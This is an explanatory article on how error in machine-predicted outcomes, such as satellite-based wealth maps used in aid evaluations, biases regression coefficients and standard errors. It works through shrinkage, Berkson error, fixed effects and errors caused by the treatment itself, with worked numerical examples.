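# Regression on Machine-Predicted Outcomes: How Prediction Error Biases Coefficients and Standard Errors, and How to Correct It

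## Why researchers use predicted outcomes, and what a regression on them assumes

A regression on predicted outcomes uses a model's estimates in place of an outcome that the researcher did not measure. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an aid project made villages wealthier. Survey teams have measured wealth in only 100 of the 1,000 villages in the study area, but a map computed from satellite images provides estimates for all of them. The researcher can use measured wealth in 100 villages or estimated wealth in all 1,000. Using the estimates gives the researcher ten times as many villages but introduces error into the outcome.

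Researchers face the same choice in real studies, on a larger scale. *Temporal Dynamics of Development Aid in Africa* (Antar, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) followed 2,166 survey sites in 35 African countries through four three-year periods between 2002 and 2013 to see whether World Bank and Chinese projects raised local wealth. All 8,664 wealth values came from a satellite-based map. *Chinese vs. World Bank Development Projects* (Daoud, Conlin and Jerzak, 2025) used the same map for 9,899 neighbourhoods in 36 countries. Surveys alone could not have supported either study, because survey teams do not return to the same neighbourhoods and each country has surveys for only some years.

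### From household surveys to a wealth map

The measured wealth behind this map comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme of large, nationally representative household surveys. According to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*, the programme has covered more than 90 low- and middle-income countries, each roughly every five years. The sampling unit is a cluster, usually a village or an urban neighbourhood. New data have been less certain since February 2025, when the US aid agency USAID, the main funder, ended its support. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that the cancelled contract halted over two dozen active surveys. A three-year Gates Foundation grant has supported the programme since July 2025, but only selected surveys can continue.

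Researchers compute the International Wealth Index (IWI) from the survey answers. Smits and Steendijk (2015), in *The International Wealth Index (IWI)*, built the index from data on 2.1 million households in 97 countries so that the same scale could be used in all of them. It covers consumer durables, access to basic services and housing quality. According to Global Data Lab's *About the wealth indicators*, each item adds a fixed number of points, with weights from a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the items that best captures their common variation. A household with none of the items and the poorest housing scores 0, and one with everything scores 100. Global Data Lab sets its poverty line at 50 and its extreme poverty line at 35. A cluster's wealth is the average IWI of its households.

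Turning survey data into an aid study takes two stages, usually done by different people. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud call these stages upstream and downstream in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*. In the upstream stage, a machine-learning team uses places where surveyors measured wealth to train a model that estimates wealth from satellite images. The team then runs the model over a whole continent and publishes the resulting map. In the downstream stage, economists or political scientists look up the map's values for the places they study and use them as data. Many downstream studies can use the same map, and the upstream team may not know about any of them.

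Markus Pettersson and others built the map used in both aid studies in 2023. According to Antar and colleagues, the training data covered about 1.2 million households in 57,195 clusters, from 138 surveys in 36 countries. The model estimates a cluster's average IWI from a sequence of satellite images centred on the cluster. The map has cells of about 6.7 by 6.7 kilometres, with one value per cell for each three-year period from 1990 to 2019.

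The true outcome Y is wealth as measured in a survey, the model inputs Z are the images, and the predicted outcome Ŷ is the model's estimate of Y. The regressor X is the variable whose association with Y the researcher wants to estimate. Here, X equals 1 for villages with the project and 0 for the rest. The prediction error is ν = Ŷ − Y, so a village with a surveyed wealth of 40 and a predicted wealth of 46 has an error of 6 points.

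Upstream teams usually fit the model to minimize its mean squared error, the average of ν². Because errors are squared, one error of 10 points adds as much to the total as four errors of 5. Teams often report accuracy as R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of Y. It equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that predicts the average for every place. Pettersson and colleagues cite values approaching 0.80 for wealth maps. If wealth has a standard deviation of 20 points across villages (a variance of 400), an R² of 0.80 implies a mean squared error of 80 and a typical error of about 9 points.

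### What the downstream regression estimates

A regression coefficient is the average difference in the outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in the regressor. The true coefficient β is the slope that a regression of Y on X would give in the whole population:

β = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X)

Cov(X, Y) is the covariance, which measures how much the two variables move together, and Var(X) is the variance of the regressor. With a yes-or-no regressor, β is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes.

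Researchers often want to estimate a causal effect. The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean difference, over all units, between a unit's outcome with the treatment and its outcome without it. If villages receive the project at random, β equals this effect. But donors choose their sites, so both aid studies need further adjustment before their coefficients can be interpreted causally. This would be true even if every outcome came from a survey. Daoud and colleagues report effects of up to 12.29 IWI points for World Bank projects (in trade and tourism) and 15.15 for Chinese ones (in emergency response). The second figure is about the distance between the two poverty lines.

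Any estimate from a sample differs from β by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If the estimator is unbiased and the standard error is correct, such intervals contain β in about 95 samples out of 100.

The village example shows why a researcher would want the map. Suppose the project raises wealth by 5 points, half the villages have it, and wealth has a standard deviation of 20 points within each group. A survey of 100 villages then has a standard error of 4 points. An estimate of exactly 5 would have an interval from −2.8 to 12.8, too wide to tell whether the project had any effect. Surveying all 1,000 villages would cut the standard error to about 1.3 and narrow the interval to 2.5 to 7.5. By using the map, the researcher hopes to get close to this narrower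 interval without visiting 900 more villages.

### How common the practice is

Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, surveyed the journals of the American Economic Association and four other leading economics journals for the years 2015 to 2024. Among papers with remotely sensed outcomes, about 50% predicted an economic outcome and then used the prediction in place of a true measurement. The rest followed a similar logic without an explicit formula for combining the two sources of data. The two-stage method is standard practice among papers that rely on satellites, phone records and similar sources, but these shares don't describe economics papers in general.

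Researchers also predict outcomes other than wealth. Rambachan and colleagues list deforestation, fires, flooding and air pollution predicted from satellite images, housing quality from roofing material, and household consumption from mobile phone transactions. They also discuss a trial that offered Indian farmers money not to burn crop residue. Surveyors could not watch every field, so the research team trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on fields that surveyors had inspected, then applied it to satellite readings of the other fields. The outcome here is yes or no, but the two stages are the same as for the wealth map.

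Outside economics, the inputs are often text. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) lists fifty examples from across the sciences. Demographers use language models to assign causes of death from caregivers' accounts of a person's last illness. Political scientists have used predicted labels for the sentiment of tweets and the censorship of social media posts. Salerno and colleagues call an estimator naive if it treats Ŷ as though it were Y, and a regression that does this is usually called naive regression.

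### Random error in the outcome and in the regressor

The usual defence of the naive regression is a textbook result about classical error, meaning error that is unrelated both to the true value and to the regressor. A bathroom scale that reads a little high on some days and a little low on others, for heavy and light people alike, has classical error. To see what such error does to the slope, substitute Y + ν for Ŷ:

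Cov(X, Ŷ) / Var(X) = Cov(X, Y + ν) / Var(X) = β + Cov(X, ν) / Var(X)

Classical error has zero covariance with X, so the last term vanishes and the naive slope equals β. (An error of the same size in every village does no harm either, since it shifts only the intercept.) The noise goes into the residual ε, the part of the outcome that the regression leaves unexplained. With N units the standard error becomes approximately

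√[ (Var(ε) + Var(ν)) / (N · Var(X)) ]

which is larger than it would be without the error, and the confidence interval widens accordingly.

In the village example, classical error with a variance of 80 raises the residual variance from 400 to 480 and the standard error by only about a tenth. The interval for 1,000 villages widens from 2.5–7.5 to 2.3–7.7, still far narrower than the one from 100 surveyed villages. But prediction error doesn't behave like the scale's error, so a wider interval isn't the only problem.

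Noise in the regressor does more harm. Suppose the researcher records X + u in place of X, where u is unrelated to X and to the residual. The slope is then

Cov(X + u, Y) / Var(X + u) = β · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(u))

The covariance in the numerator is unchanged, but the variance in the denominator is larger, so the slope moves toward zero, which statisticians call attenuation. If the error variance is one quarter of Var(X), the slope is multiplied by 0.8, and a 5-point effect becomes a 4-point one. Collecting more data does not help, because the formula describes the whole population.

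Aid data contain errors of this kind too. Some project records give only an administrative district, and for these Antar and colleagues count every cluster in the district as treated. They expect the resulting noise to attenuate their estimates. Strictly, a yes-or-no variable cannot have classical error, because a true 1 can only be misrecorded as 0 and a true 0 only as 1, but random misrecording normally pulls the slope toward zero as well.

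Predictions can also serve as regressors, as when researchers score how gendered a parliamentary speech is and use the score to explain the reactions it receives. Canen and Enamorado (2026) study this problem in *When Predictions Become Regressors*. It requires different corrections from those used for predicted outcomes.

### The assumption that a trained model breaks

Classical measurement error is unrelated to the true value, but a trained model's errors are related to it. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, show this for ordinary least squares, whose predictions are on average too low for units with high true outcomes and too high for units with low ones. Because least squares is one of the simplest prediction methods, the pattern is not specific to deep learning. Pettersson and colleagues also found it in a satellite-based wealth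 model. Compared with surveyed wealth in clusters held out of training, the model's predictions were too high in poor places and too low in rich ones.

The proof for error in the outcome requires ν to be uncorrelated with X. An error correlated with Y generally violates this requirement when X affects Y, because X and Y are then related. If the project made villages wealthier, the villages that have it have higher true wealth, where predictions tend to be too low. Their errors are then lower on average than those of the other villages, so Cov(X, ν) is negative and the naive slope is below β.

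Researchers who use such maps know that the maps contain errors but can misjudge the consequences. Antar and colleagues include fixed effects in their regressions, with a separate intercept for each cluster and each period. These absorb any error that is constant within a cluster or common to a period. Antar and colleagues write that the remaining idiosyncratic error will "reduce precision and attenuate estimated treatment effects". But purely idiosyncratic error in an outcome only reduces precision. Their estimates may well be too small, but attenuation has to come from error that is correlated with true wealth. Fixed effects do not remove that error when a cluster's wealth changes over time, which is the change the study is trying to detect.

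## Why predictions vary less than the truth, and what that does to a coefficient

As the previous section showed, prediction error adds one term to the slope:

naive slope = β + Cov(ν, X) / Var(X)

The added term is the slope from regressing the prediction error on the regressor. For a yes-or-no regressor, it is the difference between the two groups' average errors. Suppose the map is 2 points too low on average in villages with the aid project and 0.75 points too low in the others. The naive slope is then 1.25 points below β, however many villages the map covers. Errors of 10 points in individual villages would not bias the slope if the average error were the same in both groups.

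Gordon, Ayers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Remote Control* that randomly assigning the project does not make this term zero. Randomization makes X unrelated to the villages' characteristics before the project began, but the prediction error concerns wealth afterwards, which the project may have changed. For the same reason, an instrumental variable (a source of variation in X that affects Y only through X) does not ensure that the term is zero. A researcher who has measured outcomes in some of the study villages can estimate the term by regressing ν on X there. Without such measurements, the researcher has to argue for its size from how the model makes its predictions.

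### Where the shrinkage comes from

A model that predicts village wealth from satellite images averages over every difference that the images don't show, so its predictions vary less than the truth. Villages with identical images all get the same prediction. If half of them have a wealth of 30 and half have a wealth of 50, a prediction of 40 has a squared error of 100 in every village. A prediction of 30 has no error in half of them and a squared error of 400 in the rest, which averages 200. In any group with identical images, the mean is the single value with the smallest average squared error. A model that minimizes squared error over all villages therefore approximates E[Y | Z], the mean outcome among units with the inputs Z. In this example, it would predict about 40 for every village, even though true wealth differs by 20 points between the two halves.

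Now write the truth as Y = Ŷ + e, where e = −ν is the part of wealth that the model misses. If Ŷ equals E[Y | Z], then e averages zero at every level of Ŷ. Otherwise the fit could improve: if villages with a prediction of 60 had an average wealth of 63, adding 3 points to those predictions would lower the mean squared error. Error that is unrelated to the predicted value is Berkson error, after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950. Pettersson and colleagues also treat it as the natural description of a wealth map's errors. Since Ŷ and e are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

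Var(Y) = Var(Ŷ) + Var(e)

R² is 1 − Var(e) / Var(Y), so

Var(Ŷ) = R² · Var(Y)

If wealth has a variance of 400 and the map has an R² of 0.75, the predictions have a variance of 300. Their standard deviation is 17.3 points, compared with 20 for wealth.

The shrinkage factor k, the slope from regressing Ŷ on Y, follows from the same facts:

k = Cov(Ŷ, Y) / Var(Y) = Cov(Ŷ, Ŷ + e) / Var(Y) = Var(Ŷ) / Var(Y) = R²

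The slope of the reverse regression, of Y on Ŷ, is the same covariance divided by Var(Ŷ), which equals exactly 1. If average wealth on the map is 40, villages with a prediction of 80 have an average true wealth of 80, while villages with a true wealth of 80 have an average prediction of only 70. A mapmaker who checks whether places predicted to be rich are as rich as predicted will therefore find nothing wrong. But a downstream researcher who compares groups that differ in true wealth depends on the slope of Ŷ on Y.

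Lee and Chen derive the result for ordinary least squares. Let Σ_ZZ be the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_ZY the list of their covariances with the outcome. The least-squares weights are Σ_ZZ⁻¹ Σ_ZY, so the slope of Ŷ on Y is Σ_YZ Σ_ZZ⁻¹ Σ_ZY / Var(Y), which is the formula for the population R². With μ for the average outcome, they then write the average prediction at each true value y as

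E[Ŷ | Y = y] = μ + R² · (y − μ)

If true wealth averages 40 and R² is 0.75, predictions are on average 10 points too low where true wealth is 80 and 7.5 points too high where it is 10. The formula behind these figures holds exactly only if the average of each input changes linearly with Y, as it does when all the variables are jointly normal. The slope from regressing predictions on true values equals R² even without that condition.

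A more flexible model does not fix the problem if its inputs lack the information. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2026) tested this on an easy task in which the outcome was exactly twice a number x, but the training data contained x with random noise added. The slope of predicted on true outcomes was about 0.9 when the noise was a third as large as the spread of x, 0.5 when the two were equal, and 0.1 when the noise was about three times as large. A neural network with over 4,000 parameters gave the same slopes as a straight-line regression. Penalizing large weights, a common guard against overfitting, did not change the slope.

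Ting attributes the effect purely to noise in the inputs and rejects the common explanation that training data contain too few extreme cases. Noise is not the only cause for satellite images, because even a perfectly sharp image omits what people own indoors, and missing information shrinks predictions just as noise does. Pettersson and colleagues add that having few extreme examples also contributes. If the training data contain one image of an area with a wealth of 80 and thousands of similar images of areas with a wealth near 70, the prediction for the first area will be close to 70. More training data can reduce this additional shrinkage, but not the shrinkage caused by what the images omit.

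Real models are not exactly at the minimum, so k only approximates R². When predictions have the right overall average, the exact relation is

k = ½ · [ R² + Var(Ŷ) / Var(Y) ]

which puts k halfway between R² and the ratio of the variances. A map with an R² of 0.75 whose predictions have a standard deviation of 16 instead of 17.3 has a variance ratio of 0.64 and a k of about 0.70. One sign of such a departure is a gap between R² and the squared correlation of Y and Ŷ, since the two are equal when Ŷ = E[Y | Z]. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, report 0.63 and 0.68 for their Africa-wide model. It is safer to measure k on held-out labelled places than to read it off a published R².

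### When the regressor affects the prediction only through the outcome

Suppose the project changes the images only by making villages wealthier, and this extra wealth looks the same from above as any other wealth. The prediction error is then non-differential: once Y is known, X carries no further information about Ŷ. A village with a wealth of y has an average prediction of μ + k(y − μ), whether or not it has the project. Two groups whose true wealth differs by β therefore have predictions that differ by k times β:

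naive slope = k · β, or R² · β if the model predicts E[Y | Z]

If the true effect is 5 points and the R² is 0.75, the naive slope is 3.75. The bias formula gives the same answer. Each extra point of true wealth lowers the average error by a quarter of a point, so errors average 1.25 points lower in the project villages than in the others, which reduces the slope from 5 to 3.75.

Lee and Chen prove this for least-squares predictions, and Pettersson and colleagues prove it for a randomized treatment and any linear shrinkage. Adding more villages narrows the confidence interval without reducing the bias, so the interval can exclude the true value. With predictions for 1,000 villages, half of them with the project, the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 5.9 and still contains the true value of 5. With 10,000 villages, it runs from about 3.1 to 4.4 and excludes it.

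Some conclusions still hold under this kind of error. Since k is positive, the naive slope has the right sign, and it is zero when the true effect is zero. Two effects estimated from the same map shrink in the same proportion, so their ranking is also right. But real effects are underestimated and harder to detect. Pettersson and colleagues warn that a true effect of 5% can appear as 2 or 3%, and that an evaluator may then conclude that a useful programme had no impact.

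Economists have the same problem with survey data. A US panel survey follows households' income and wealth but has limited information on their consumption, which a separate budget survey records in detail. Both surveys record food spending, so researchers have used the budget survey to estimate how total consumption relates to food spending, and then predicted consumption for the households in the panel. Crossley, Levell and Poupakis (2019), in *Regression with an Imputed Dependent Variable*, show that regressing this prediction on wealth gives β times the R² of the prediction model, provided that wealth affects food spending only through total consumption. The R² is typically between 50 and 70%, so the estimated coefficient is 30 to 50% too small. In their simulation, with a true coefficient of 1 and an R² of 0.56, the estimates averaged 0.556 over 10,000 repetitions.

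Restoring the lost variance does not necessarily restore the coefficient. *Predicting missing values* (2026) compares filling gaps in an outcome with the prediction alone, which understates the spread of the data, and with the prediction plus a random draw, which preserves the spread. Crossley and colleagues tried both. The true outcome had a variance of 5, and the plain predictions had a variance of 2.78. Adding randomly drawn residuals brought the variance back to 5.00, but the average coefficient was still only 0.555. The residuals are unrelated to X, so they increase the variance of Ŷ but not its covariance with X, which the slope depends on. A wealth map can therefore attenuate an effect even if its values vary as much as surveyed wealth.

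The econometric analysis of such errors goes back to *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* (Hyslop and Imbens, 2001), which was concerned with survey respondents. Someone who doesn't know last year's income exactly may report a best estimate. If the estimate is optimal given what the respondent knows, its error is unrelated to the estimate and must therefore be related to the truth. Hyslop and Imbens found that optimal-prediction error attenuates the slope when it is in the outcome and leaves it unbiased when it is in the regressor, the reverse of the textbook rules for classical error. In the regressor case, X = X̂ + u, with u unrelated to the prediction X̂. Then Y = βX̂ + βu + ε (leaving out the intercept), and if ε is also unrelated to X̂, regressing Y on X̂ gives β.

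### When the regressor is among the model's inputs

The bias also depends on what information the prediction uses. Hyslop and Imbens (2000, working-paper version) show that optimal predictions can lead to overestimates as well as underestimates, depending on the respondent's information and how the errors are correlated.

US censuses before 1940 did not ask about wages, so economic historians often give each worker an income score, the median income in the worker's occupation in 1950. *A Machine Learning Approach to Improving Occupational Income Scores* (Saavedra and Twinam, 2017) splits the effect of a regressor such as gender into the part that comes from which occupations people enter and the part that comes from pay differences within an occupation. The score captures all of the first part but only a fraction φ of the second, where φ is the share of the variation in occupations' earning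 potential that gender accounts for. Suppose women earn 10 dollars a week less than men, 2 because of their occupations and 8 within them, and φ is 0.1. The estimated gap is then 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.8 dollars.

If the predicted income is instead the average for each combination of occupation and gender, the full gap of 10 reappears. The general argument takes one line. When X is one of the inputs Z, or can be computed from them,

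E[Ŷ | X] = E[ E[Y | Z] | X ] = E[Y | X]

Each group's average prediction equals its average outcome, so the naive slope is β. The predictions still vary less than the truth, but the missing variation is unrelated to X. Saavedra and Twinam also cover the case in between, where the predictor includes a variable correlated with X but not X itself. The bias is then smaller but does not disappear.

They could check the scores against real earnings in the 1915 Iowa State Census, one of the few early sources that recorded earnings. The standard score understated the racial earnings gap by half and the gender gap by 95%. Scores that also used race, sex, age, industry and location produced gaps very close to the true ones.

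For a satellite map, it is enough that the images reveal X, as they may for a paved road or a large irrigation scheme, even if X is not a separate column in the training data. If the model predicts the correct average wealth for similar-looking places with and without the road, regressing its predictions on the presence of the road recovers the wealth difference between them. But the estimate then depends on how roads and wealth were related in the training data. Crossley and colleagues note that a researcher can avoid the bias without any correction by predicting the outcome from exactly the variables that the later regression will use, though the second regression then only returns the coefficients of the first.

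The result therefore may not hold when the training data come from somewhere else. The model approximates E[Y | Z] for the places where its training data were collected, but the study needs E[Y | Z] for its own villages after the project. Suppose that in the training surveys, villages with metal roofs are 15 points wealthier than otherwise similar villages with thatch, because families buy metal roofs once they can afford them. A housing project then gives metal roofs to every family in the treated villages, which raises their wealth by 5 points. The map may show a rise of nearly 15 points, even though the model's conditional mean was correct for the training villages.

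If no training village had the project, the training data contain no information about average wealth in villages that do, and a larger network or longer training can't supply it. In the best case, wealth from the project looks like ordinary wealth from above. Then the earlier result applies, and an effect of 5 points appears as 3.75.

Training a model to predict Y may not remove errors that are related to X. Gordon and colleagues attribute to Fong and Tyler the more optimistic view that it should, because a model with such errors could still be improved. Gordon and colleagues reply that training only balances errors over the training examples. Kinds of places that are rare in the training data, or that have poorer images, have little influence on the fit, and a model simple enough to give stable predictions may be right on average but wrong for those places. They also cite work showing that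 adding the treatment variable to the inputs can increase the bias in some cases. The optimistic view therefore holds only if the training data represent the study population and include enough examples with and without the treatment.

The African wealth map only partly meets these conditions. Some of its training clusters presumably had aid projects nearby. But an image doesn't show who financed a clinic, and a single model fitted to the whole continent reflects the average relation between landscape and wealth across many countries.

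### Controls and fixed effects

Most studies add control variables. The coefficient on X then equals the slope on X̃, the part of X that the controls do not explain (a result known as the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem). The bias formula keeps its form:

naive coefficient = β + Cov(ν, X̃) / Var(X̃)

Here β is the coefficient from a regression of Y on X and the same controls. The shrinkage now depends on how closely the predictions follow the truth among places with the same values of the controls. Crossley and colleagues show that if both the prediction model and the regression include the controls, the partial R² replaces the ordinary one. The controls leave some variation unexplained, and the partial R² is the share of it that the other inputs explain. Suppose the images and controls together explain 75% of the variation in wealth, and controls such as region and urban status alone explain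 50%. The partial R² is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, so a 5-point effect shrinks to 2.5 points.

Restricting the sample can have a similar effect. *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (Yeh, Perez and colleagues, 2020) found that much of its model's explanatory power came from separating wealthier places from poorer ones, and less from separating the poor from the near poor. An evaluation confined to poor villages therefore relies on such a model's predictions in the range where they are least informative.

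Fixed effects are the most demanding controls. Giving each village a separate intercept is equivalent to subtracting the village's average from each of its values, so only changes over time remain. The relevant shrinkage factor is then the slope of these deviations in Ŷ on the same deviations in Y. Subtracting the average removes errors that are constant over time, as noted earlier in the discussion of Antar and colleagues, but it also removes the permanent differences between places, which a map usually captures best. Roads, building density and field patterns separate rich places from poor ones for decades, while a few more refrigerators or phones will change a village's wealth index within a few years and leave little trace in an image.

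Suppose wealth has a variance of 400 between villages and 25 within villages over time, and a map explains 80% of the first and 15% of the second. Its overall R² is (320 + 3.75) / 425, or 0.76. If the errors in the predicted changes are also Berkson errors, so that places with a predicted rise of 2 points have really risen by 2 on average, a panel regression multiplies the true effect by 0.15, and a 5-point effect shows up as 0.75 points. A researcher who relied on the overall R² might expect 3.8 points.

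That condition is important because predictions can be equally accurate on changes but shrink them by different amounts. The factor equals the correlation between predicted and true changes times the ratio of their standard deviations. If predicted changes explain 15% of the variation in true ones, the correlation is 0.39. With Berkson error, the ratio of standard deviations is also 0.39, so the factor is 0.15. If random differences between one year's images and the next instead made the predicted changes as spread out as the true ones, the factor would be 0.39 and the panel regression coefficient would be almost 2 points.

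In the panel that Crossley and colleagues model, food spending responds to total consumption in the same way whether one compares households or years. The factor for levels therefore also applies to changes, and a single rescaling corrects both. This may not hold for wealth maps, because the image features that distinguish one place from another may differ from those that change when a place grows richer.

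### Measured accuracy on levels and on changes

In an early benchmark, Yeh and colleagues trained a network on surveys of more than 500,000 households in 19,669 African villages. In countries left out of training, its predictions explained about 70% of the variation in village wealth. They measured changes in wealth by pairing neighbouring DHS clusters from different survey years and, separately, by using a smaller survey that returned to the same households. With either measure, the predictions explained only 15 to 17% of the variation in changes.

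In their comparison of image types, models that used only night-time lights predicted levels almost as well as models that used daytime images. But the night-light models explained less than 1% of the variation in changes, probably because the lights in the sampled villages hardly varied over time. A researcher who picked a map by its R² across places could therefore have chosen one with almost no information about the changes that a panel study measures.

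Survey error accounts for part of the low figure. Wealth in the sample rose by only 0.08 standard deviations on average, and random error in either of two surveys can hide a change that small. In simulations, Yeh and colleagues found that any model would have had difficulty doing much better. Because of this noise, the share of the effect that a panel regression keeps (the shrinkage factor) can be well above the measured R² for changes. Suppose surveyed changes have a variance of 100, of which 40 is real change and 60 is survey noise, and predicted changes have a variance of 15. The measured R² is 0.15, but the slope of predicted changes on real ones is 15/40, or about 0.38, because the measured variance includes survey noise that the images cannot predict. Yeh and colleagues got better results with less noisy targets. Their predictions explained 35% of the variation between villages in an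 index built directly from changes in the assets that households owned, and up to 50% after averaging over districts.

Zheng and colleagues have since predicted changes in wealth much more accurately. They first trained a model on three million pairs of satellite images taken in different seasons of the same year, so that it would respond less to seasonal differences, and then fitted it to measured wealth. They tested it on full censuses taken ten years apart in Malawi and Mozambique. When trained on complete census data, it explained 69% of the variation in ten-year changes in Malawi and 46% in Mozambique. Competing models that predicted wealth levels fairly well often explained almost none of the variation in changes.

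The last column below shows the coefficient a panel regression would give for a true effect of 5 points if the shrinkage factor equalled the share of changes explained.

| Study and setting | Levels explained | Changes explained | A 5-point effect becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues, villages | 70% | 15–17% | about 0.8 |
| Yeh and colleagues, districts (index of asset changes) | 83% | up to 50% | up to 2.5 |
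| Zheng and colleagues, Malawi, full censuses | 85–87% | 69% | 3.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Mozambique, full censuses | 73–74% | 46% | 2.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Malawi, 5% of early labels | 62% (early year) | 31% | 1.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Mozambique, 5% of early labels | 51% (early year) | 29% | 1.5 |

The improvement since 2020 is only partly due to the better model. A census covers every household in an area, so its averages contain less sampling noise than a survey's. Wealth also has more time to change over ten years. In Malawi the earlier census explained only 42% of the variation in the later one, and in Mozambique it predicted later wealth worse than a single national average would have.

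Few aid evaluations have data like these. In the last two rows, Zheng and colleagues kept the full recent census but used only 5% of the labels from the earlier one, and the share of changes explained fell to about 30%. A map trained on DHS surveys, which rarely return to the same places, is closer to these rows than to the full-census results. Antar and colleagues' map comes from a network with a component that follows images over time, which may help it detect change. Because of the fixed effects, their estimates depend on how well the map captures changes within clusters between three-year periods, a much shorter span than the decade between the censuses.

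## Prediction errors that depend on the regressor

If a wealth map's errors are non-differential, a project's effect looks too small but keeps the right sign. This no longer holds when equally wealthy villages get different predictions depending on whether they have the project. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, give a formula that covers both cases. They study proxies in general, such as arrest records that stand in for crime. The formula comes from regressing the prediction error on the regressor and the true outcome together:

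ν = c + αX + γY + r

The remainder r is unrelated to X and Y. The slope of ν on X is then α + γβ, so

naive slope = (1 + γ) · β + α

The factor 1 + γ is the shrinkage factor among villages with the same X. The new term, α, is the average gap between the predictions for villages with and without the project that are equally wealthy. If α is zero, the formula reduces to k · β. But α can be of any size and either sign. With a shrinkage factor of 0.75, it can do the following:

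| True effect | α | Naive slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3.75 | too small |
| 5 | 1.25 | 5 | correct by coincidence |
| 5 | 10 | 13.75 | bias larger than the effect |
| 5 | −5 | −1.25 | wrong sign |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | effect from nothing |

A map's accuracy barely depends on α. In the last row, if half the villages have the project, the gap of 3 points adds 3² × 0.25 = 2.25 to a mean squared error of about 100, which lowers R² by about 0.006. But with predictions for 1,000 villages, the spurious estimate of 3 has a standard error of about 1.1, so a researcher would report a significant effect.

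### How the error becomes related to the regressor

Gordon and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to show whether and how prediction error is related to the regressor. In each diagram, the regressor X affects the outcome Y, and the prediction Ŷ depends on Y and on the error ν. With classical error, neither X nor Y nor any cause of X affects ν. Each of the other diagrams adds a link between X and ν.

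**Error driven by the outcome.** Here an arrow runs from Y to ν. Shrinkage is the main example. Pettersson and colleagues measured an average slope of 0.79 for their satellite-based wealth models, which would reduce a 5-point effect to about 4 points. The relation can also be nonlinear. Gordon and colleagues cite satellite measures of air pollution that understate high concentrations. If such a measure stops rising above some level, a policy that brings extreme pollution down to that level will appear to have no effect.

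**Error driven by a third variable.** In this diagram a variable W affects both the regressor and the error. Satellites see more trees per unit of map area on a steep slope than on flat ground, so forest maps tend to overestimate cover there. Steep land also has fewer roads. Suppose that roads have no effect on forest, and that true cover averages 40% everywhere. A map is correct on flat plots but 10 points too high on steep ones:

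| | Plots with a road | Plots without a road | Mapped cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 100 | 400 | 50% |
| Flat | 300 | 200 | 40% |
| Average mapped cover | 42.5% | 46.7% | |

The naive regression estimates that roads reduce forest cover by 4.2 points. Gordon and colleagues built a simulation on this pattern in which roads had no true effect, and a standard model's predictions still gave a significantly negative estimate.

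Comparing steep plots only with steep plots, and flat with flat, would remove the bias. But a researcher may not think to do this, because steepness does not affect true forest cover in this example and so is not a confounder in the usual sense. A regression with measured cover as the outcome would not need to control for it. A predicted outcome requires more controls, because they must include whatever affects both the regressor and the prediction.

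**Error caused by the treatment.** Gordon and colleagues give the example of a cash transfer whose recipients invest in irrigation and high-yielding crops, which a map may mistake for forest. Suppose a lottery gives cash to half the farms in a district, and each recipient converts a tenth of the farm from dry cropland to irrigated crops. If the map classifies half of the irrigated land as forest, mapped forest on recipients' farms rises by 5 percentage points, although actual forest cover has not changed. If 4 of the 10 percentage points converted had instead been correctly mapped forest, the programme would have reduced forest cover by 4 points, but the map would show a gain of 1 point.

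Random assignment balances only what precedes the treatment. Errors that depend on slope, soil or rainfall therefore cancel out, but errors that depend on irrigation do not, because irrigation comes after the lottery and only on the recipients' land. The trial gives an unbiased estimate of the programme's effect on the mapped outcome, which is its effect on the true outcome plus its effect on the prediction error.

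An instrument has the same limitation. Suppose only some of the farmers who win the lottery take part, so the researcher uses winning, V, as an instrument for participation, X. The estimate is Cov(V, Ŷ) / Cov(V, X). If participation raises the prediction by 5 points beyond any change in forest, then Ŷ = Y + 5X plus errors unrelated to V, and the estimate equals β + 5. The instrument removes the bias from farmers choosing whether to take part, but not the bias from participation's effect on the prediction error. Controlling for irrigation is not a simple solution either, because the programme changed irrigation and may have affected forest partly through that change.

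### Projects that change the image more than they change wealth

A cash-transfer trial in rural Kenya shows how large this problem can be for wealth. The charity GiveDirectly gave 1,000 dollars to eligible households in 328 randomly chosen villages and nothing to households in 325 others. Only households with thatched roofs were eligible. In *Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning to Evaluate the Impact*, Huang, Hsiang and Gonzalez-Navarro (2021) measured buildings in satellite images taken after the trial and found that each transfer added 7.9 square metres of building area and 13.6 square metres of tin-roofed area. To convert each change into wealth, they divided it by the number of square metres associated with an extra dollar of wealth among the control households, for whom they knew both wealth and housing.

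Surveyors found that the transfer raised wealth by 556 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power. Total building area implied an increase of 425 dollars, which is reasonably close. Tin-roofed area implied about twice the survey figure, because treated households had more tin-roofed buildings than control households with the same wealth (a positive α). Huang and colleagues suggest that the eligibility rule led families to think the money was meant for roofs.

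Their method converts one housing feature at a time, so the result does not give α for any trained wealth map. But a network trained on surveyed wealth can also use roofs, and its users can't easily tell whether it does. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend relying on features that the project does not affect directly. This reduces precision; the 95% interval from building area, 61 to 788 dollars, was about five times as wide as the survey's.

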